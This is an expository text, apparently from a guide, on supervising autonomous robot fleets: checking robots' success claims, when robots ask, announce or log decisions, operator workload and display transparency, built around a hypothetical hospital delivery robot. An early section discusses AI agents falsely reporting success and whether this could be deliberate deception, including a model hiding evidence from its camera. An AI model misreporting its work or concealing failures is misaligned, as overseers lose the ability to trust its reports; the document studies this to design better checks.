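Random spot checks are more useful for estimating the error rate. If 10 of 100 randomly chosen claims are false, the true rate is probably between about 4% and 16%. That range is precise enough to show that the robot needs attention, but not to show whether a software update has cut the rate from 10% to 8%. The checks also have to happen before anyone moves the samples.

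Waiting for staff to notice failures by themselves is a poor substitute for checking the robot's claim. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 complaints about software agents from Reddit, 10.3% of which described agents that misreported what they had done. In one complaint, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice.

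Random checks therefore work best alongside targeted ones. Staff should inspect every job where a mistake would be serious, and every claim that conflicts with the separate model's output or the fridge's data. They should also look at reports that mention a mishap. The log should keep each claim beside its evidence so that staff can review both if a sample goes missing.

### Mistake or deception?

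A false claim of success could have at least three causes. The model may have misjudged the scene. It may usually end jobs by reporting success, whatever the scene looks like. Or it may have detected the failure and reported success to deceive.

Chen and colleagues found that for each of the ten models they analysed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the model had made no progress. They say the models may have misjudged the result or may have ended with a success report out of habit, and that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

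Two of Codex's false claims in RUIBench are some evidence that it was not trying to hide its failures. In one, Codex claimed to have set up a chain of dominoes but added that one had fallen. In the other, it said it had put a chess knight on the right square and mentioned that the piece was lying on its side. A report written to hide a failure would probably omit these details, but two examples are not enough to rule out concealment across hundreds of claims.

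The fresh look at the images shows that GPT-6 Astra could recognise most of the failures, but not that it had recognised them when it made the claims. None of these studies examined the models' internal workings for signs that they had detected a failure, or tested whether false claims became more common when the model had something to gain. Their results give no good reason to assume deception, but they cannot rule it out.

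The cause of a false report affects which check a hospital can rely on. Reviewing the robot's images again can catch an honest mistake or a model that reports success out of habit. A model trying to deceive could turn its camera away from the tube on the floor, but it could not change the reading on the fridge's own scale without putting something on the shelf.

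## Choosing which decisions a robot asks about, announces or only logs

Robot 7's reroute would have surprised its supervisor even if every report from the robot had been accurate, because it sent none about the reroute. Reporting all 480 of the fleet's hourly choices would overwhelm the supervisor, so for each kind of choice the designer has to decide whether the robot should:

- **ask**, and wait for an answer before acting;
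- **announce** the choice, and act without waiting;
- **log** the choice, so that people can look it up later.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled underwater machines at MIT, published a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer can share a decision. The table applies a common later version of the scale to Robot 7 as it stands in front of the bed.

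| Level | What the machine does | Robot 7's reroute |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Leaves the choice to the person, at most listing options or recommending one | The supervisor picks the corridor |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The robot waits until the supervisor agrees |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | The robot gives ten seconds' notice, then turns |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person | The supervisor gets a message about every reroute |
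| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request | The supervisor can look up the new route |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if its program selects the event | The supervisor gets a message if the software rates the reroute as important |
| 10 | Acts without involving the person | The supervisor gets no message |

From level 7 upwards the machine acts without approval, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out. Level 9 could have left the supervisor unaware of Robot 7's reroute, because the robot's software would have had no reason to rate it as important. The scale also does not account for timing. A message at 10:15:50 and one at 10:16:30 would both meet level 7, but only the earlier one would have let the supervisor stop the robot before it reached the cleaner.

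Engineers often use two broader terms. Under **management by consent**, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Under **management by exception**, it acts by itself, and the person steps in only to stop or change something. In *A Review of Hazard Identification Techniques for Autonomous Operations in Norwegian Aquaculture*, Yang, Utne and Thieme (2018) apply both terms to an underwater robot that inspects fish-farm nets. In the mode they class as consent, the pilot chooses a depth and heading, and the robot holds them. In the mode they class as exception, which was still under research, the pilot names only a stretch of net, and the robot plans its own path along it.

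The likely human errors differ between the two modes: a pilot who sets the depth can enter the wrong number, while one who only supervises can miss a problem or notice it too late to intervene. Since one robot can work in both modes, a designer should choose between them for each kind of decision instead of once for the whole machine.

### Four questions for each kind of choice

Four questions are enough to sort most choices:

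1. Can the choice be undone?
2. Could it hurt someone?
3. Is there time for the operator to answer?
4. Would the operator act differently if told?

The robot should announce a harmless, reversible choice if the operator might act on the news, and only log it otherwise. If a choice is irreversible or could hurt someone, the robot should ask the operator first if there is time. If there isn't time, it should take its safest option and announce that immediately.

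| Choice | Can it be undone? | Could it hurt someone? | Time to answer? | Would the supervisor act differently? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a trolley to pass | Yes | No | Yes | No | Log |
| Call a lift again after no response | Yes | No | Yes | No | Log |
| Reroute through another corridor | Yes | Unlikely | Yes | Possibly | Announce |
| Stop hard for someone who steps out | Yes | Yes, if the load tips | No | Possibly, if someone fell | Stop, then announce |
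| Drive on after bumping into something | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask |
| Skip a ward that is expecting blood samples | Not if the samples spoil | Yes, by delaying treatment | Yes | Yes | Ask |

The designers have to answer these questions in advance, with people who do the supervisor's job. The robot cannot answer the fourth because it has no information about what the supervisor has promised a cleaner. But if the supervisor marks the south corridor as occupied, the robot can ask before rerouting through it instead of only announcing the reroute.

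Repetition can also change whether the robot should ask, announce or only log. One unanswered lift call is routine, but after the third, the samples may be late and the supervisor could send a porter to fetch them.

A question is wasted if the supervisor has no basis for saying no. Suppose the robots ask whether to drive on after brushing against a curtain, and the supervisor has agreed all 100 times. The true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is too high to stop asking if the occasional "curtain" is a patient's gown. A sensor that can tell the difference would be better than continuing to ask someone who approves every request from the same blurred image.

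### What the messages cost

Suppose the rule leads the fleet to ask about 1% of its choices and announce 5%. A question takes the supervisor 30 seconds and a notice takes 5:

- 480 × 1% = 4.8 questions an hour, × 30 seconds = 144 seconds;
- 480 × 5% = 24 notices an hour, × 5 seconds = 120 seconds;
- 144 + 120 = 264 seconds, or about 7% of the hour.

The total depends heavily on where the designer draws the lines.

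| Policy | Questions an hour | Notices an hour | Share of the supervisor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about 1%, announce 5% | 4.8 | 24 | 7% |
| Ask about 5%, announce 5% | 24 | 24 | 23% |
| Ask about 1%, announce all the rest | 4.8 | 475 | 70% |
| Ask about everything | 480 | 0 | 400% |

ANSI/ISA-18.2, a US standard for alarm systems in process plants, provides a benchmark. It treats an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as likely to be acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. It defines an alarm as a signal that requires a response. The fleet's 4.8 questions an hour would be below the lower figure, and the 24 notices would not count as alarms as long as the supervisor can safely ignore them. If each notice sounded a tone and needed a click to dismiss it, the supervisor would have about 29 alarms an hour, more than twice the upper figure.

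Questions also share that allowance with every other alarm. The cross-check between two position sensors, set to a limit of 2 metres, produced about 22 false alarms in a shift, or nearly three an hour. Together with the questions, that makes about 7.6 messages an hour, not counting alarms for real faults. The plant figures are only a starting point for a hospital, but they show why one person should manage the allowance for all messages. Otherwise, separate teams could each add a few reasonable alarms without anyone noticing that the total had become too high.

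### When every robot asks at once

Hourly averages of how often robots request help hide the worst peaks. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

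Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo promised better emergency procedures and, as Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports, a software update that would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case.

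The hospital fleet could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If both lifts fail and all 12 robots ask what to do, the supervisor needs six minutes to answer them one by one, and the last robot waits five and a half minutes before the supervisor gets to it. A single question covering all 12, such as "Both lifts are out. Hold all deliveries to the upper floors?", would take 30 seconds to answer.

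Each question a robot asks also needs a default action in case nobody answers. A hospital robot can pull in beside a wall and wait, but a car in the middle of a junction needs a different default because waiting there blocks traffic.

### How many robots one person can handle

**Fan-out** is the number of robots that one operator can handle. The usual estimate uses two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again:

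fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the operator can help nine others in the meantime, so the fan-out is 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10.

For the hospital fleet, the formula gives an implausibly high fan-out of 9,000 ÷ 30 + 1 = 301 robots, because each robot asks only 0.4 questions an hour, or one every 150 minutes (9,000 seconds). This leaves out the notices, which take 10 seconds per robot per hour, and the time the supervisor needs to work out what is happening before answering. If that takes a minute, each robot takes up 0.4 × 90 + 10 = 46 seconds of the supervisor's time an hour, and the estimate falls to 3,600 ÷ 46 = 78 robots. With 78 robots, the supervisor would have no spare time, so any cluster of questions would cause a backlog. Planning for a supervisor who is busy half the time would halve the estimate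 to 39.

People also divide their attention badly, which no version of this calculation includes. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, had 16 people direct teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The robots had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. Teams of about six collected the most objects, but the number of robots left inside rose with every increase in team size. Scores were highest with four to six robots.

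People given eight robots could have left two outside and scored as well as with six. Three people did this, but most sent in too many robots and spent the last minute trying to get them out. The researchers then built a model to calculate which robot most needed attention. They concluded that operators should be able to overrule such a model, using it only as a guide, because small changes in the situation could make its advice wrong.

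These results do not set a limit of six for a hospital, because the simulated robots needed a new destination after every trip and help with every pickup, whereas a delivery robot can work for hours without either. At the other extreme, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43. If each question took 30 seconds, an agent who never paused could answer 120 an hour, fewer than three per car. According to Markey (2026), companies would not tell the senator how often remote staff intervene, so nobody outside the industry can check how close the agents come to that limit. A hospital can refuse to buy unless the supplier discloses this rate, and should ask for the rate in the busiest ten minutes as well as the average.

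### Does an operator's involvement help?

Asking an operator is only worthwhile if the answers improve what the robots do. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied this in 16 search missions, in which three or four ground robots typically looked for objects such as ropes, helmets and mannequins. Four of the missions were earlier runs in caves, which the researchers analysed afterwards. Operators had steered the robots by hand only 3.6% of the time in those runs, which raised the question of whether the robots needed operators at all.

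The other 12 missions were a controlled comparison on an outdoor course, with two expert operators. In six, the operator could redirect or steer the robots at any time. In the other six, the operator could only confirm the objects the robots reported.

| | Operator could intervene | Robots on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Emergency stops for safety | 2 | 3 |
| Average delay before the operator reviewed a find | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

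Most of the difference in objects found came from one pair of missions, in which the operator's team found 14 and the autonomous robots found seven. An obstacle had left a narrow gap that the robots could not get through on their own. The scores were equal in three of the other five pairs. So the operators helped mainly at one difficult spot and added little on easy ground, which supports having robots ask for help when they make no progress. There were too few emergency stops to show any difference in safety.

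Directing the robots also meant that the operators took longer to look at what the robots had found. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which people who distrusted the robots took over and rolled them, damaging the hardware. But the operators also lacked useful information. One said the only way to know about a motor fault was to notice that a robot hadn't moved, and asked for alerts. A motor fault is easy to classify under the sorting rule, because an operator who knows about it will send another robot.

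### When the robot and the operator both take control

Some robots can take control from the operator as well as hand it over. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) tested a search robot that either the operator or the software could switch between driving itself and following the operator's joystick. In simulation, this gave better results and less workload than letting only the operator switch.

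The advantage disappeared with a real robot. Twelve people drove it through offices and a corridor, looking for hazard signs and for soft toys that stood in for victims.

| Who could switch modes | Average time | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joystick only) | 366 s | None |
| The operator | 328 s | 9.1 |
| The operator and the software | 350 s | 15.1 |

The 350-second average did not differ reliably from either of the others, so the experiment does not prove that the software slowed people down. But 15 switches in 350 seconds is about one every 23 seconds, and participants described the software as intrusive. The software rated their driving by how closely they followed the planned path to the centre of each office, so when someone drove closer to a sign to read it, this counted as poor driving and the software took over. The operator then took control back.

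Runs with more software switches also took longer. The struggle may have cost time, or slower drivers may have triggered the software more often.

Chiou and colleagues suggest software that predicts what the operator is trying to do, explains its switches and negotiates a handover instead of forcing one. The sorting rule leads to a similar design. Taking control from an operator mid-manoeuvre could cause a collision, and the robot usually has time to ask a question such as "Continue to the next office?" If the operator doesn't respond and the joystick is idle, the robot can reasonably take over. Every switch also changes the mode, so frequent switching can cause mode confusion even when each switch is justified.

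### Advising a vehicle or driving it

An operator's responsibility after answering a robot's question depends on what the robot does with the answer. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) divides a self-driving vehicle's work into sensing, planning and acting. If the operator's input goes into sensing or planning, the operator is giving **remote assistance** and the vehicle still drives. If it goes directly to controls such as the steering or brakes, the operator is **remote driving**.

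Whether an operator's input counts as assistance depends on how the vehicle uses it, not on the operator's equipment. For example, an operator could turn a steering wheel to show which way to go round an object, and this would still be assistance if the vehicle treated the movement as information and planned its own path.

A remote driver has to watch continuously, while an assistant can usually look away after answering. But according to Shi and colleagues, if the assistant's advice takes the vehicle beyond the conditions its designers built it for, the assistant must keep watching until it is back within them. For example, if a car stops for an object and the assistant says that it is safe to drive over, the car may then ignore the object that its collision avoidance had detected.

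If a hospital robot stops at a shiny strip of floor because its scanner mistakes the strip for a step, a supervisor who tells it to continue should also watch it cross. If every question needed an extra minute of watching, handling messages would take about 15% of the supervisor's time instead of 7%.

Asking late also has a drawback, because the robot may have to stop and wait for an answer. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, compare the two methods for self-driving lorries. They argue that a remote driver can take over on the move, while assistance generally requires the lorry to stop first, which can disrupt traffic at roadworks. Hans works for a company that sells remote driving, and the comparison rests on reasoning about scenarios, not road tests. Still, the point about stopping applies to any robot that asks questions. A hospital robot that keeps moving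 at 1.5 metres per second would have to ask 45 metres before a problem to give its supervisor 30 seconds to answer. Often it will not see the problem that early, but stopping in a corridor is much less risky than stopping on a motorway.

### Checking what the operator takes for granted

An operator's command can reveal a false belief before it does any harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, propose that a robot check the unstated assumptions in an instruction before carrying it out. Someone who says "pass me the water" assumes that there is water in the cup. Their system works in four steps:

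1. A language model lists what the instruction takes for granted and what evidence would test it.
2. The robot gathers that evidence from its own sensors, connected devices or records of who may do what.
3. The model drops any suspected problem that the evidence does not support.
4. The robot goes ahead, asks, refuses or suggests an alternative.

The system checks each instruction for five kinds of mismatch. The instruction may make no sense for its purpose, such as an instruction to use water on an electrical fire. It may also be physically impossible, come in the wrong order, break a rule or social norm, or conflict with what another person wants.

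The researchers ran ten household and workplace scenes five times each and compared the system's decisions with those of three human judges. The system was right about whether to intervene before acting in 43 of 50 trials, compared with 21 for the language model alone, without the evidence. It did worst in the two scenes where people disagreed, such as when a doctor said to continue a treatment and the patient said to stop. In each of these, it gave the expected response in three of five trials. The researchers wrote the scenes to fit their own five categories, so the system may score lower on instructions that nobody planned. However, they used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by 2026, and a newer one might score higher.

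For the hospital fleet, the idea would help most with the "resume" button, whose effect depends on the robot's mode. If the supervisor presses it while a robot in return mode is still carrying samples, the robot could ask, "Go to the charger with samples on board?" This check needs only a rule that compares the cargo with the destination, not a language model. Such a check would not have helped the cleaner, because the supervisor spoke to the cleaner by phone and the robot received no instruction to check.

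### The case for telling operators little

Some designers prefer to make the robot safe by itself and leave the operator out of most decisions, as Waymo does with its robotaxis. According to Reuters, the company says that the on-board system remains the primary authority in real time and that a car usually resolves its questions on its own.

This approach makes sense because people who watch reliable machines become complacent, and the link to them can fail. Their interventions can also make matters worse, as happened with the robots that rolled in the cave. The San Francisco backlog also supports the approach, because the cars already had a rule for dark signals and some of the trouble came from asking people to confirm it. If a robot's safety depends on a reply within seconds, the design is at fault, and sending more messages will not fix it.

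But a robot can depend less on its operator without telling the operator less. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots*, found that people with poor awareness of a remote robot's situation relied more on its autonomy, yet their performance fell even when the automation worked reliably. The operators in the search missions could not send help to a robot with a motor fault until they noticed that it had stopped.

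The two sides disagree mainly about whether the operator knows anything that the robot doesn't. A robotaxi helper who sees only what the car sends usually has little to add until the car asks. A hospital supervisor takes calls from cleaners, porters and wards all day, and much of what they say never reaches the robots. Robot 7's supervisor needed to know about its reroute through the south corridor, even though the robot didn't need permission to go that way.

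## Showing modes, reasons, intentions and doubt on the display

A message about a reroute helps only if the supervisor notices and understands it. A supervisor watching 12 robots looks at each for a few seconds at a time. In those seconds the display has to show, roughly in this order, who has control, what mode the robot is in, what has changed, what the robot will do next, why, and what its confidence level is.

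### Who has control

A hospital robot might be driving itself, following the supervisor's joystick, or controlled by a technician beside it with a tablet. Labels such as "You" and "Technician, Ward 4" are better than "Manual", which doesn't show who is controlling the robot. As with the quarry haulers, the label should change only when the robot confirms the new controller. The display also needs a label for a robot that nobody controls.

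A display that names the person in control can still mislead if an automatic function can overrule that person. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) describes software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down during manual flight when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. Boeing assumed the function would never need a pilot's help, so pilots had no way to see that it was active, and their operations manual did not mention it. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor activated the function, and the pilots struggled against a system they could not understand.

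A workable rule for a robot's display is to show any function that is acting against the operator's command. If the obstacle sensors stop a robot while the supervisor is pushing the joystick forward, the screen should show "Stopped by obstacle sensor". Otherwise the supervisor may think the joystick has failed. The researchers do not conclude that every automatic function needs its own light. Showing everything would overload people, and electronic stability control in cars saves lives while working silently.

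### The current mode

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, France, killing 87 people. The leading explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that took the setting as 3,300 feet a minute, a much steeper descent. The display read "-3.3" in one mode and "-33" in the other.

People easily miss such a small difference when they already expect a particular mode. A better design changes something the operator has to look at anyway. On the hospital map, Waiting and Held robots could have symbols of different shapes. Colour alone is not enough, since about one man in twelve has trouble telling some colours apart. The "resume" button could be labelled with its actual effect, "Continue to Ward 4" or "Return to charger", so that operators don't have to remember the mode before pressing it.

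Operators also need to know what a mode means for them more than what it is called. "Waiting: will move when the path clears" warns a porter's colleague in the control room that the stopped robot will move, which "Waiting" alone does not. A countdown, such as "Held in 0:20", warns the operator before the mode changes automatically. Full sentences take up space, so the display could show them only for stopped robots, where mistaking the mode is most dangerous.

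### What has changed

The display should highlight each change until the supervisor has opened it, and should show the old value beside the new one, as in "South corridor (was north)". A supervisor who has spent a minute on Robot 3 may have missed changes on the 11 other robots. Showing only current values does not help much, because "Driving" looks the same before and after a reroute. If highlights faded after ten seconds, a supervisor who glances at each robot once a minute would miss five out of six.

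With a list of events on the display, the supervisor doesn't have to remember earlier values. *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (Meijer, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2024) presents a screen designed for a police robot that inspects illegal drug labs, with a timeline of events on the left, a map of explored and unexplored places in the centre, and live video on the right. In the hospital, a supervisor returning from a ten-minute phone call would have about four announced changes to read, compared with 80 if the list included every choice the fleet made.

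A reset can remove the evidence of a change. If the supervisor's browser stores the highlights, reloading the page deletes them, and the new route looks like the original plan. A robot that restarts after a scanner fault may also come back with the status "OK". The control room's server should keep unread changes, including faults that have cleared, such as "Scanner failed 10:20, working again 10:21".

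Sound can reach a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* reports higher awareness when cues came through two channels rather than one, which supports pairing a tone with an urgent visual alert. The display should sound a tone only for messages that need a response, because otherwise the fleet's routine notices would sound like alarms.

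### What the robot will do next, and why

The route line on the map should show the robot's current plan, not the one it had at departure. It should reach at least 45 metres ahead to give the supervisor 30 seconds to respond. Drawing the more distant part as a dashed line would show that it may still change.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, reports that people supervising drones had better awareness when they could see flight paths, including projected ones. A drawn path cannot show what a stationary robot plans to do. A message such as "Waiting for lift B, will go to lift A at 10:21 if there is no answer" can, and it lets even a new supervisor foresee a trip through a crowded entrance hall.

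A reason is useful if it helps the operator decide what to do. "Bed blocking north corridor" is useful, unlike "Obstacle", because the supervisor can ask a porter to move the bed. "Path cost above threshold" may accurately describe the software's calculation, but it would hardly satisfy the EU's requirement, where it applies, to explain planned actions in terms operators understand.

Each reason also takes time to read. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) recommends matching the level of detail to the phase of the task and showing more about the machine's intentions during planning or when uncertainty is high. A delivery robot's display would therefore give a reason when the robot departs from its plan, but not while the trip goes as expected.

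### How sure the robot is

If the display shows "87% confident", the supervisor can't tell whether the figure refers to the robot's position, an object it has recognised or its chance of arriving on time. The supervisor also has no reason to act differently at 87% than at 80%.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested simpler labels. In the study, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, the software also labelled its advice "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time).

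| | Highly confident | Somewhat confident |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that students accepted | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice that students rejected | 64% | 74% |

The students used the labels, but their choices were no more accurate than those of people without labels. A low-confidence label made them more suspicious of all advice, without making them reliably better at identifying wrong advice.

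Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that had a better result. Pilots who saw how confident the software was in each piece of advice about icing were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But showing confidence helped because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it.

A robot's display should show doubt in a form that helps people decide what to do. A supervisor who sees "Position may be 4 metres out" knows not to rely on the map near a doorway. With "Arrives between 10:19 and 10:24", a ward can decide whether to send someone. These ranges need checking against real trips. A range meant to hold nine times in ten should contain about 90 of every 100 arrivals.

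### The transparency model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or **SAT**, is the most widely used framework for deciding what such a display should contain. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed it at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The model sorts information about an "agent", such as a robot or planning program, into three levels.

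| Level | What the operator sees | Example for Robot 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and intended actions | "Driving to Ward 4 through the south corridor" |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | "Bed blocking north corridor" |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | "Arrives between 10:19 and 10:21" |

The levels follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, with two differences. A planned action belongs to Level 1, and only its expected result belongs to Level 3. The levels also don't have to build on each other. An operator in a hurry may need the proposed action and its likely outcome but not the reasons.

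The model's goal is for trust to match the agent's reliability. If the display shows that an agent often makes mistakes, the operator should trust it less. An experiment that finds only that transparency raised trust therefore hasn't shown that the transparency helped.

### The US Army's test

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested three displays on 45 college students, 15 per display. The students watched a simulated ground robot travel with a squad of soldiers through six scenarios and answered questions about it along the way.

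The first display showed the robot's status with four icons, for its sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications, which turned green, yellow or red. The second added reasons by marking zones where shelling, jamming or rough ground could affect the robot, and zones that would help it. The third added a second set of icons for the robot's expected condition at the end, and made zones fainter where the information was uncertain.

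| | Status | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on four questions that every display could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust score before and after | 54.6, 52.7 | 57.2, 60.7 | 61.5, 60.1 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 38 | 37 | 41 |

The status display did not contain the answer, so the rise from 31% to 86% shows that students could read the added zones, but we can learn little from it about whether reasons improve awareness more generally. On the four comparable questions, the combined results differed significantly among the groups, but no two groups differed significantly on any single question.

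Adding projection (what would happen next) to the display brought no measurable gain over showing status and reasons. However, none of the eight questions was about what would happen next, so the test was unlikely to show a benefit from projection. Trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasons, and workload did not differ significantly.

Later tests with similar squad robots had mixed results. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, one found that more transparency improved people's understanding and predictions, while others found no effect on awareness.

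### When people accept or reject advice

The clearest benefits come from tasks in which software proposes a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. In the experiment with 200 missions, students saw a simple display for half of the missions. For the other half, the display also showed how the software had calculated its advice and what it expected to happen. Among students who saw no confidence labels, the fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91%, while rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72% to 73%.

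For 100 missions, of which the software got 75 right and 25 wrong, this works out as follows:

- **Simple display:** 64 correct acceptances and 18 correct rejections, or 82 good decisions.
- **Fuller display:** 68 correct acceptances and 18 correct rejections, or 86 or 87 good decisions.

Students also decided about a second faster and reported less workload. But they still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong plans.

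Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments of this kind and found the same pattern. The fuller display made people faster and more accurate, but all of the gain in accuracy came from accepting good advice, and the display also made them more inclined to agree with the advice. That is a serious weakness for a robot supervisor, whose main job is to catch the occasional bad plan. In the new experiments, the fuller display even contained the software's error, for instance by leaving out a weather symbol that the software should have considered.

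The researchers let participants choose the fuller display for each mission, hoping that people would study the details more carefully if they had asked for them. Participants chose it 41% of the time, more often for missions that seemed difficult. This did not improve their decisions, and they did not choose it more often when a mistake would cost them more money. A hospital display should therefore not hide an important reason behind a "Why?" button, because supervisors may not press it when the stakes are highest.

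### Control rooms and cockpits

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. These crews had more to do than students choosing between two vehicles.

The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers and protective devices. The displays showed automatic activity beside the component it affected. Dedicated screens and spoken messages gave further detail. Crews responded faster to faults and found the work less complex. In the second experiment, they also rated their awareness higher when messages gave both the failure and its cause.

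In the third experiment, crews supervised a single program that started up the whole plant. Two additional screens listed the program's current step, alerts, planned actions and history. The crews handled faults no better, and van de Merwe and colleagues report that the crews detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its systems less. The experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so it cannot show which mattered. The result is still a reason to put Robot 7's new route on the map the supervisor already uses, instead of in a separate window.

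An extra panel also hindered pilots. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators do four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: steering, watching warning lights, managing fuel and answering radio calls. Software could take over tasks when it estimated that the aviator was overloaded. In half the sessions, a panel showed this estimate and the thresholds at which the software would act. The panel raised workload, and the aviators understood and predicted the situation better without it.

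The panel explained the software's rule for helping, which an aviator doing four tasks at once may not need to know. The result is good evidence against filling a busy screen with explanations of the automation, but weaker evidence against showing a robot's route, which the supervisor needs to make a decision.

The evidence for transparency is mixed. Only two of the experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found higher workload, but 12 of the 17 used students or other non-specialists. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Skraaning and colleagues consider it premature to treat SAT as a validated guide, partly because designers have put the same kind of information at different levels. SAT works well as a checklist for finding missing information, but a team still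 has to test whether its own display helps.

### Signals from the robot itself

People near a robot usually can't see the supervisor's screen. They rely on the robot's lights, sounds and movement, and so does an operator working beside it.

Each signal suits a different situation. A turn light is quiet and familiar from cars, but the cleaner in the south corridor was facing away and would not have seen it. A chime that began 15 metres behind the cleaner would have given ten seconds' warning, but a robot that chimes in every corridor will annoy a ward at night. A projector can draw the robot's path on the floor, and the path can appear around a blind corner before the robot does. A path that extends 3 metres ahead gives only two seconds' notice at full speed, and bright sunlight or a shiny floor may hide it.

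A robot's movement can also show where it is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable movement, which matches what people expect when they know the goal, from legible movement, which lets them work out the goal. The shortest path to a door on the left may run straight ahead for most of its length. A robot that moves left early takes a slightly longer path, but people can tell sooner which door it is heading for.

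Visitors have no training, so a robot should use few signals, each with one meaning. A flashing amber light that can mean "turning", "waiting" or "fault" doesn't help them much. The signals and the supervisor's map need to come from the same current plan. Otherwise the robot may signal left while the screen shows it going straight.

### When the robot and the user disagree about the facts

Sometimes a robot's plan makes sense only given an error in its model of the world. **Model reconciliation** means finding and removing such differences between the robot's model and a person's. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments.

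The user asks a question such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model extracts the object and action, then compares them with the robot's records:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Is the action already possible, so that there is no real disagreement?
3. Has the robot located such an object in the room?
4. Is the action blocked by an unmet condition, or has the robot never been trained to do it?

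The answer gives the explanation, and the user can correct it. If the robot treats a microwave as closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!", and the system corrects the record. If the robot hasn't located a cup, the system checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view.

The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. It explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet conditions 79% of the time, and it gave a good recovery suggestion 78% of the time. Many mistakes came from the names in the robot's records. One kitchen cabinet was stored under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy on unmet conditions to 92%. The researchers have not yet run a user study, so it is unclear how much the explanations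 help people.

Letting the user correct the robot creates a new risk, because the user may be wrong. For example, a hospital supervisor might mark a fire door as open after a phone call, and someone might close it before Robot 3 arrives. The robot can use the correction to plan its route, but it should drive through only if its sensors show that the door is open. The correction should expire, and the map should show who made it and when.

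### Handing over control

An operator who takes over a robot has to deal with a situation they didn't create. In the Army study, the software either took and returned tasks by itself or suggested a change and left the decision to the aviator. When aviators made the decision, they kept a much better understanding of the situation, and their reliance on the automation better matched its performance. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge that a forced transfer may still be necessary if a person doesn't respond.

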